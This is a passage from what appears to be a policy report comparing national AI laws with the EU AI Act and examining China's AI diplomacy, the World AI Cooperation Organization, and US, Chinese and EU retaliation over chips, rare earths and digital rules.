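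Korea's rule for advanced models is narrower than the EU's, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Schwab and colleagues explain that Korea's rule covers only models that pass 10^26 operations, count as state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 100 billion × 50 trillion, or 3 × 10^25, operations by the usual approximation. The EU would presume that this model carries systemic risk, but Korea's rule would not cover it.

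Of the five, **Brazil's** bill, PL 2338/2023, most resembles the AI Act. It bans some uses of AI, classifies others as high-risk, requires impact assessments and ties fines to revenue. The Senate approved it in December 2024 with additions not found in the EU's law, including payment for creators whose work developers use for training. But the bill was still in committee at the end of July 2026, more than three years after its introduction.

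**Vietnam** passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law follows the EU in sorting AI systems by risk and requiring checks on the riskiest before use, but its risk levels are simpler. Systems already running have until 2027 to comply.

**Kazakhstan's** AI law, signed in November 2025 and in force since January 2026, bans uses such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation, much as the EU does, but its fines are small for a large company.

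**California** took a different approach with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework for their most advanced models. It does not cover hiring software or medical devices. Its requirements resemble the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others (2026) that found no direct EU counterpart for SB 53's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident".

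The EU, Californian and Korean laws differ more in their penalties than in their wording. A company with a turnover of $10 billion risks a fine of up to $300 million in the EU for breaching its duties on AI models. In California it risks $1 million per violation. In Korea it risks about $20,000, which is so little that a foreign developer could reasonably choose to pay it rather than comply.

Other governments have drafted more AI laws like the EU's than they have passed. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the exception, with two AI laws that echo the EU's, though analysts doubt that it has the means to enforce them. The study found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks besides Peru, and Canada's bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Schwab and colleagues also found bills in Kenya, Chile and Nigeria that would impose duties on providers, none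 of which had passed by the end of July 2026.

### Copying, or several answers to one problem?

Two governments may both regulate hiring software because they worry about bias, without either having read the other's law. Good evidence of copying therefore has to come from features that a legislature would be unlikely to invent on its own.

By that test, the four risk levels, the list of high-risk uses and the ban on social scoring probably came from the EU wherever they appear. Brazil, Vietnam and Kazakhstan appear to have borrowed from the EU. Korea seems to have taken its risk categories from the EU but its computing threshold from the US. Korea and California both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the number in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, while the EU's is 10^25.

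Judging by the terms they defined, most drafters did not start from the European text. "General-purpose AI" as a legal category comes from the AI Act, but Schwab and colleagues found that only eight of 52 definitions were for that term, while 27 were for "generative AI".

The most likely explanation for California's law is that the state was responding in parallel with the EU, rather than adopting its rules. SB 53 grew out of a stricter state bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it draws on commitments AI labs had already made. The EU's Code drew on the same commitments, so the two texts would be similar even if neither was based on the other.

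*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with a theory that treats the Act as one approach among several, with regulators learning from one another as they go. The second theory fits Korea well, but it fits Kazakhstan less well because the Kazakh law repeats European categories with little sign of experimentation.

Some features of the Act have barely spread. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, gives two reasons: the Act relies on institutions that other places don't have, and it settles political disputes that were peculiar to the EU. A country that copied the term "high risk" would still lack the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and a single market that needs 27 states to accept one another's checks. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance (2026)* adds that critics worry EU-style rules suit poorer countries badly,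 because their economies, social norms and capacity to enforce are different. It also points to a competing model, the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These principles are much easier to adopt because they carry no penalties.

### Delay and enforcement

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks the Act has faltered as an example because the EU keeps delaying it and may lack the political will to enforce it against the leading developers. A minister in Brasília who wants strict rules for hiring software can't cite Europe's as proof that such rules work, because they don't yet apply. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act Provider Briefing* (2026) finds that many of the issues that matter most to providers are still unclear two years after the Act entered into force, so a country that copied the Act would also copy that uncertainty.

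The counterargument is that the EU postponed only part of the Act. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the Commission's enforcement powers and the transparency duties took effect on schedule in August 2026. At a September meeting, the board of national AI authorities was already discussing recent incidents and enforcement priorities. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn support this view, because no other government had used a general AI law to demand such answers from a leading American developer.

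The reply is persuasive for models, though a request for information takes little effort and a fine would be much stronger evidence of enforcement. It doesn't address high-risk systems, the part of the Act that foreign legislatures have mostly borrowed. So far, the delay has hurt the EU on high-risk systems, while enforcement has helped it on models, where it had almost no imitators.

Neither can explain the laws that already exist. Korea, California and Kazakhstan had settled their texts before the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and Vietnam passed its law three weeks later anyway. Brazil's deputies can still wait to see whether the Commission fines anyone before they decide how much of the European model to keep.

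## What does China's AI diplomacy offer and ask for?

In its AI diplomacy, China asks partners for political support more than for legislation, so its agreements can fit alongside other countries' rules. In July 2026, Brazil signed a Chinese agreement setting up WAICO, the new AI organisation in Shanghai, while its deputies were still considering an EU-style AI bill. Brazil could sign without changing the bill. Kazakhstan signed the same day and Vietnam two weeks later, although both already had AI laws that borrow from the EU's.

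### Four documents, 2023–2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for the countries of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The initiative is a non-binding statement of China's principles and promises no money. Some of the principles, such as testing AI according to its level of risk, would also fit in a Western policy document. Others respond to the chip controls that the US had tightened the day before. China opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. It also supported talks within the UN on an international institution for AI.

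The second document is a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. Capacity building means training, equipment and advice that help another country develop or govern a technology. More than 140 states co-sponsored the resolution, which covers only non-military AI. It is a recommendation, so rich countries have no legal duty to follow it. The United States supported it, and China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March. Supporting China's resolution therefore did not show that a country preferred China to the United States.

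China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. In it, China calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, in translation) and urges governments and companies to act in 13 areas, from data and energy use to safety and standards. No other government signed the plan, and countries can choose which sections to follow.

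The cooperation plan of July 2026 differs because Chinese ministries have to carry it out. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued it with other departments. It covers eight areas, which are data, computing power, ecosystems (chiefly open-source software), the use of AI in industry, talent, rules and standards, governance, and ethics. On data, China wants "trustworthy cross-border data spaces" in selected sectors, which would let organisations in different countries share data under agreed safeguards. It also wants to give developing countries more access to computing services. Global Times lists many such aims but no budget or quantities. Developing countries could cite the plan in talks with Chinese officials, but it doesn't entitle them to any computing time.

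### What China signs with individual partners

China's agreements with single governments take several forms. A joint statement records what two leaders agree on and usually has no legal force. A memorandum of understanding sets out joint work between ministries or agencies and is usually non-binding too. A dialogue commits officials to keep meeting, as China and Singapore have done on digital policy since June 2024. Training schemes are the most tangible, because China pays for courses that foreign officials attend.

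**France** and China issued a joint declaration on AI when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. Both governments supported safe and trustworthy AI and closer international cooperation, and China welcomed the AI summit that France was planning. China sent a vice-premier to that summit in February 2025 and signed the closing statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The declaration did not change French law, and it mainly committed China to taking part in discussions, which China did.

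**Russia** got a closer political commitment that same month. Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold regular consultations on AI, coordinate their positions in international bodies and support each other's conferences. They also condemned the use of technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' AI. Russia has since joined WAICO, so the diplomatic side of the agreement is working. Russian developers would benefit more from chips than from consultations, but China has few chips to spare.

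**Malaysia** shows that announcements can be a poor measure of China's AI diplomacy. When Xi visited in April 2025, the two countries exchanged 31 agreements and memoranda covering AI among other subjects. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend equipment by 2026. Her ministry withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry described the project as private and not endorsed by the government. BIS had warned a week earlier that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules.

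Zambia has mostly given China diplomatic help. In December 2024 the two countries launched a Group of Friends at the UN to promote cooperation on AI capacity building. That September, China had offered African governments a joint centre for digital technology and 20 digital projects. These promises cover the whole continent, so each government still has to negotiate its own project and find out who pays. It is easier to see what China has delivered in training. Also in September, it ran its first AI capacity-building workshop in Shanghai, for participants from dozens of countries.

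China also works through regional groups such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members also include Russia, India and Pakistan. The organisation's leaders agreed to support one another's AI investment projects "on a voluntary basis", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They also want to coordinate governance rules and technical standards while respecting national sovereignty. India could accept this wording and also join Pax Silica.

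### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the only part of this diplomacy based on a treaty. China proposed it on 26 July 2025 in response to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide, according to CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster. Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai.

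The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Its stated aims are broad enough for almost any government to accept: to promote international cooperation and governance and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more specific functions, which are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

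Signatories kept arriving after the ceremony. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By November there were 38 founding members, among them:

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| East and South-East Asia | Brunei, China, Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam |
| Rest of Asia and the Caucasus | Georgia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
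| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela |

The first 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports a larger turnout at the conference that opened the next day, with official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations. The organisation has members on four continents, but China is the only leading AI power among them.

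#### Votes and money

Members' influence depends on the voting rules. 央视新闻's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by Chinese state television, mentions provisions on organs, decision-making and membership but doesn't explain how members vote. Under consensus, any member, including Dominica or Russia, could block a decision that China wanted. If each member had one vote and a simple majority sufficed, 20 of the 38 could outvote China. Weighted voting, as at the International Monetary Fund, could give China control.

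Money could matter as much as votes. Neither the foreign ministry nor 央视新闻 gives a budget, but the UN's scale of contributions offers a rough guide to who could pay. China provides about 20% of the UN's regular budget, Russia about 2% and Brazil about 1.4%. If the other members of WAICO together accounted for 2%, and WAICO divided its costs in the same proportions, China's share would be:

20 ÷ (20 + 2 + 1.4 + 2) ≈ 79%

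China would then pay nearly four-fifths of the bill and host the staff. Smaller members could still win votes, but they would struggle to carry out a programme China declined to fund.

#### Ratification

A state that has only signed the agreement is not yet a full party to it. A government usually signs first and then confirms its consent through its own constitutional procedure, by ratification or by a simpler step called acceptance. Until then, international law only requires a signatory not to undermine the treaty's purpose. 全国人民代表大会常务委员会 (2026), the standing committee of China's legislature, approved ratification on 6 November, less than four months after the signing.

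China was the first member to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organisation, and it promised to get the organisation working (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). The other members' ratifications will be a better test of interest than their signatures, since an ambassador can sign quickly, whereas a parliament may ask what membership costs before ratifying.

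#### Does it compete with the UN?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and argued that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His welcome gave WAICO some legitimacy but did not make it a UN body.

Critics see WAICO as a rival to the UN's own efforts. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. The UN already had its own plans, and in August 2025, a month after China proposed WAICO, the General Assembly's resolution *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025) set the terms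 for an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A small country with two or three AI specialists in its government may not be able to send them to both UN meetings in Geneva and WAICO meetings in Shanghai.

China's answer is that WAICO will support the UN. One of the three priorities that 央视新闻 reports is to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. Critics who accept the OECD's AI principles can't object to WAICO merely because it is outside the UN, since the OECD is too. A fairer criticism is that China's 2023 initiative favoured discussing a new institution within the UN, but China then set one up outside it, where it did not need the consent of Washington or Brussels.

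### What China offers

At the Shanghai conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). If China spread the places evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the UN's main group of developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. If it reserved them for WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year.

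These numbers are small compared with China's other training. In 2024 China promised Africa alone 60,000 places over three years on courses of all kinds. But 37 trained officials would make a real difference in Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, though a much smaller one in Indonesia.

Xi also promised to help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. Progress on this promise is hard to judge because weather and disaster agencies in more than 40 countries had already accessed MAZU's products through the cloud by the time he spoke, which would meet the target if access counts as use. A stricter test would be whether national weather services issue warnings with MAZU and whether those warnings reach people in time. China's weather agency has started to offer equipment that lets foreign agencies produce AI forecasts themselves, which would transfer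 more skill than giving them finished forecasts.

The third promise was a set of centres for applying AI, developed with six groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League, the South-East Asian group ASEAN and BRICS. Part of this was not new, since China had already opened an AI centre with BRICS in 2024.

| Offer | Promise | Delivery so far | What China could later withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
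| Training | 5,000 places over five years | Workshops since 2024 | Future places |
| MAZU | Use in 30 countries | Cloud access for agencies in over 40 | Cloud access, satellite data and repairs |
| Application centres | Centres with six groupings | At least one open before the promise | Money and staff |
| Open-weight models | Support for sharing, but no quota | Many models free to download | New versions, but not existing copies |

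Computing services look hardest to deliver. Pan Helin, an expert who advises China's industry ministry, told Global Times that providing them to developing countries was a key focus of the July plan. But Huawei can't make enough AI chips for Chinese customers, and sending servers abroad leaves fewer for them. China can more easily offer computing for a crop-disease app than for training a large model.

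Open-weight models cost the Chinese government much less to offer, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have already paid to train them. They are also the hardest part of the offer for Xi to guarantee. Companies release their models to attract users and developers, and may stop when keeping the next model closed would earn them more.

A free model can still be expensive to run. Stored at one byte each, the 1.6 trillion parameters of Meituan's LongCat 2.0 take up 1,600 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

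1,600 ÷ 80 = 20 chips

A ministry would therefore need at least three standard eight-chip servers just to load the model. A model with 32 billion parameters would take up 32 gigabytes and fit on one chip. Most governments that want to run a Chinese model on their own machines will choose one closer to the smaller size.

### Who uses Chinese models and equipment?

Foreign developers use Chinese models widely. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers. Downloads are a crude measure, since one company's automated system can fetch the same model thousands of times. A clearer example of adoption is Singapore's national AI programme, which in November 2025 released a language model for South-East Asia built on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions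 on American models.

The spread of DeepSeek's chatbot looks more political. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and its use in Africa at two to four times that in other regions. Microsoft sells a competing product, so it has an interest in alarming Washington about Chinese rivals. But the three country figures are believable, because American companies restrict or don't offer their services there. All three countries joined WAICO later, so their membership can't explain their use of DeepSeek.

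Price probably explains more of the use of Chinese models than diplomacy does. A BMW representative at the Shanghai conference told Ma and Zhang that his company used Qwen and DeepSeek, and praised their cost efficiency. Global Times, as a state newspaper, had good reason to report this. But neither a German carmaker nor a start-up in Nairobi gains a seat in an international organisation by choosing a cheap model.

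China has been supplying equipment for much longer. By one widely quoted estimate, Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G mobile networks. These networks carry AI services to people's phones, and because of them Huawei has engineers and contacts in many African capitals. They aren't evidence that Huawei has exported many AI chips. It has had those in quantity for only a few years and needs them at home.

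### What China asks for

Xi's main request, made in the same speech as his promises, was that other countries oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This is a criticism of American chip controls and of bans on Chinese equipment. Governments that repeat the phrase help Beijing argue that the controls are an abuse of power rather than a normal security measure, though this doesn't restore Huawei's access to foreign chip factories.

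China also wants partners to defend sovereignty, by which it means each state's right to govern AI and online content as it chooses. In its 2023 initiative, China asks AI suppliers to respect the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. A government can sincerely support this principle whether it fears foreign election propaganda or wants to silence critics at home, because the principle protects whatever choices a state makes.

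In the UN, China can turn such support into votes. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, which criticised undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. The resolution did not lift any export controls, and ten months later BIS imposed much stricter ones. Votes may matter more in bodies that make technical rules, such as the International Telecommunication Union, where a Chinese proposal has a better chance if thirty governments support it.

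China's joint statements often place AI next to unrelated requests, especially for support of its position on Taiwan, so it is hard to tell what China wants in return for any one offer. A country may have accepted that position decades before anyone offered it an AI workshop, in which case China is offering the workshop in return for support it already has.

### Is it influence without rules?

The claim is largely right in law. According to CCTV News (央视新闻), WAICO will not impose "unnecessary" restrictions on members' AI development or affect their cooperation with others, though that wording allows for some restrictions. A member will probably have to pay contributions and may have to grant the organisation's staff certain legal privileges, but it doesn't have to ban social scoring or create a regulator. Kazakhstan, a founding member, can keep its own ban on social scoring.

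WAICO's work on standards could change this. If it agreed on a test for medical AI that suited Chinese software, hospitals in member countries could require that test in their tenders, as they could require EN 18286. No such standard exists yet, and WAICO would have to compete with ISO and IEC, which have much more experience.

Chinese content rules can also affect the answers a Chinese model gives abroad. China requires chatbots offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. If Ethiopia's education ministry built a history tutor on one of these models, pupils might get evasive answers that Ethiopian law doesn't require. If the model's weights are open, engineers can retrain it to fix this, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. But the ministry would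 first have to notice the problem and find engineers to do the work.

A country's dependence on China varies with what it accepts. A Tanzanian university keeps any open-weight model it has downloaded, and can later switch to an American or European one at moderate cost. A service that runs on a Chinese company's servers is easier to cut off. Physical networks create the strongest ties, because new parts have to work with old ones. Ethiopia's state telephone company awarded Huawei and ZTE contracts worth $1.6 billion in 2013, then fell out with ZTE over the cost of upgrading equipment that ZTE had installed. The telephone company brought in Sweden's Ericsson for part of the work, but had to reopen a large project to do so.

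American suppliers create the same kind of dependence, and the US government has cut off foreign customers more often. A buyer in Jakarta who worries about relying on Huawei also has to worry that BIS will refuse the next licence for Nvidia chips. Running a Chinese model on a local server may leave that buyer the most freedom.

Chinese commentators say that critics overlook how little choice most countries had before. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, argues that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. Good evidence supports the second point. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Kenya had no vote on the AI Act, and Malaysia had no vote on the American rule that now requires licences for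 its chips.

But WAICO's members gain a say only over what WAICO does, not over which models Alibaba releases, where Huawei sends its chips or what Chinese censors require. The argument is also weaker against the UN than against Washington or Brussels, because the Global Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members, including the 155 that have not signed up to WAICO.

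## How do the three powers retaliate against one another's rules?

China does not punish countries for staying out of WAICO, but it has cut off supplies in response to other governments' chip rules. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use. All three powers now have economic weapons of this kind, so the neat distinction between them does not hold for retaliation. China licenses minerals much as the US licenses chips, the US threatens to raise the cost of entering its market, and the EU has a law that allows it to retaliate against both.

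### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles strong at high temperatures. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of magnets. The US responded by stopping sales of chip-design software to China. In July, after talks in London, it lifted this control, which was only weeks old, in return for China approving more magnet licences.

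China expanded its export controls much further on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. It added five more metals and claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to ship certain products, mainly magnets and specialised materials, between two foreign countries if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making.

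The first test resembles the American *de minimis* rule, and the second the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with US technology. Suppose a Japanese factory sells $1 million of magnets to a German robot maker. Chinese metal worth $1,000 would bring the sale under Chinese law, whereas at the usual American share of 25% it would take $250,000. (For some chipmaking tools the American share is zero, which is stricter still.)

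China also said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports used to make advanced chips, the machines that produce them, or AI with potential military uses. A Japanese supplier to TSMC could therefore have needed Beijing's permission for a shipment that never passed through China. Europeans objected to American rules in 1982 on the grounds that goods have no nationality, and the same objection applies to Chinese magnets. Beijing would also have struggled to enforce its rule, because a magnet maker may not know where its supplier's supplier bought a few grams of metal. Beijing's real sanction, like that of BIS, was to refuse further supplies.

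Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in South Korea, and each side then suspended its newest rules for a year. China suspended its October controls, and the US suspended the extension of its rules to subsidiaries. The American rule had already been in force for six weeks, but the Chinese tests for foreign-made goods never took effect because they had been due to start on 1 December.

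AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027. The wider trade truce ends the same day, according to Ng. The pause never covered the April 2025 licences for seven metals, which are still required, Global Rift notes.

China has also suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, though it still forbids sales of dual-use goods to the US military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China announced the suspension on 24 November, five days after the new American rule on data-centre chips took effect. Beijing had warned of countermeasures against that rule, so the concession suggests that it valued the truce more than retaliation. It may also have been delaying its response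 until January.

### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The main entries, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe them, are:

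| | Banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained on China's "core data" | Trained on "important data", or meeting any one of three tests: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performing ones built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Those above set levels, such as reliably splitting a task into 20 steps |
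| Hacking tools | Software that writes and mutates malicious code | Software that helps find security flaws |
| Chips | None | Designs for stacked AI chips and flash memory |

The parameter test will probably catch more models than the training-operations test. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, just under the limit, but its training took only a tenth of 10^26 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

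The exemptions are broad. China's commerce ministry told Xinhua that the need for a licence depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Brazilian company that uses a Chinese model over the internet receives answers rather than technology, so the developer needs no licence. The developer would need one to install a restricted, unpublished model on the Brazilian company's servers. The rules don't cover technology that is already public, and companies that publish new open-source technology or run their own data centres abroad can get automatic licences. The ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members, which would give membership some commercial value.

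Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, even though the draft was open for public comment until 15 November. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad.

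Whether the draft is retaliation is debatable. The ministry calls it routine and says it targets no country, while an analyst quoted by Chan sees a response to Western restrictions. 荣 traces it to Manus, an AI agent developed in China by a company that moved to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion, and China prohibited the purchase in April 2026. 荣's explanation fits the text best, because the draft covers transfers of ownership and know-how but lets companies keep selling services. It would keep Chinese technology under Chinese control without depriving American developers of much, since they have stronger models.

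The same state-linked account described the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule as a path China "did not take". But that rule had the same computing threshold for models as Beijing's proposed control, and a similar exemption for published models. Washington repealed its control on models a month after Beijing proposed its own.

### American pressure on EU digital law

The US government has mostly attacked two EU laws other than the AI Act: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax or fine American technology companies. That August he threatened to restrict chip exports to countries that kept digital rules he considered discriminatory. He would have been using a national security tool against allies' consumer and competition laws.

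After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September, Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, which permits tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million. The US trade representative then named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, among them Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

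The trade deal of 2025 gave Washington little on these laws. In a joint statement that August, the US capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU promised not to charge American platforms for using its telecoms networks, and both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also promised specific changes to its rules on deforestation and companies' supply chains, but none to the AI Act. The deal received final approval only in the summer of 2026, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 6 July.

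The EU conceded more on chips. It said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to stop technology leaking to countries of concern. The US had used tariffs to win a promise on export controls, something it had also sought from the Dutch by other means.

American pressure may have influenced the AI Act, but the evidence is weak. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration, shortly before the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus. But there were other possible reasons for the delay. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that July, and the technical standards were late. The proposal delayed the high-risk duties, while the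 duties for general-purpose models, which affect American developers most, had begun on time. The Commission had also published the Code of Practice despite the US mission in Brussels objecting to the draft.

### The EU's two defences

The EU adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023, after China had blocked imports from Lithuania in a dispute over Taiwan. It defines coercion as a foreign government's use or threat of trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The procedure has several steps:

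1. The Commission examines the case, normally for up to four months.
2. The member states decide whether there is coercion, normally within eight weeks. At least 15 of the 27 must agree, representing 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to negotiate an end to it.
4. If that fails, the EU can impose tariffs, exclude foreign companies from public contracts, or restrict their services, investments and intellectual property.

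American chip controls mostly fall outside this definition, because they restrict what companies may sell and don't require Brussels or The Hague to change a law. The MATCH Act, with its 150-day deadline for allies, fits much better. Washington would answer that it was protecting its security, and the EU has to consider whether a foreign government has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise. Several member states would also hesitate to start a trade war with the country that supplies their chips and much of their defence.

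The EU has never completed the procedure under its Anti-Coercion Instrument against any country. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for using the instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days, before the Commission had opened a case. He may have been responding to falling share prices as much as to the European law.

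The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 protects companies from foreign laws listed in its annex, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It forbids EU companies to obey those laws without the Commission's permission, gives foreign judgments based on them no effect in the EU, and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause. The American chip rules are not in the annex, but the Commission could add them unless Parliament or the member states objected.

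But this would force ASML to choose between breaking EU law by obeying BIS and disobeying BIS, which could lose it the American light source in its machines. Companies faced a similar choice in 2018, when the EU added renewed American sanctions on Iran to the blocking statute's list. Most large European companies left Iran anyway. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that companies may escape the ban in some cases if obeying it would cost them disproportionately, so the statute is easier to escape when American penalties are heavier.

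China also has a blocking law and has used it against the EU. On 19 August 2026, its justice ministry found that the Commission had claimed improper extraterritorial jurisdiction when it investigated the online retailer JD.com under the EU's foreign subsidies law, according to the 24 August issue of the Shenzhen bulletin. The AI Act could produce a similar clash. 荣 lists Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as an unpublished model with more than 2 trillion parameters. If Baidu offered it in Europe, the Commission could demand its weights, but Baidu would apparently need Beijing's permission under the draft catalogue to send them.

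### Nexperia, caught between the other two

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. BIS put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. Dutch court documents show that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape BIS's planned restrictions on subsidiaries.

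BIS issued those restrictions on 29 September. The next day the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, saying the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court soon suspended the executive. The minister denied acting for Washington, and there were separate grounds for concern about mismanagement, but the timing made his denial hard to believe in Beijing.

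On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company made most of its silicon in Germany and Britain but packaged about 70% of its chips in the Chinese city of Dongguan, so it could not simply supply customers from Europe. Honda cut production in North America, and Volkswagen warned of stoppages.

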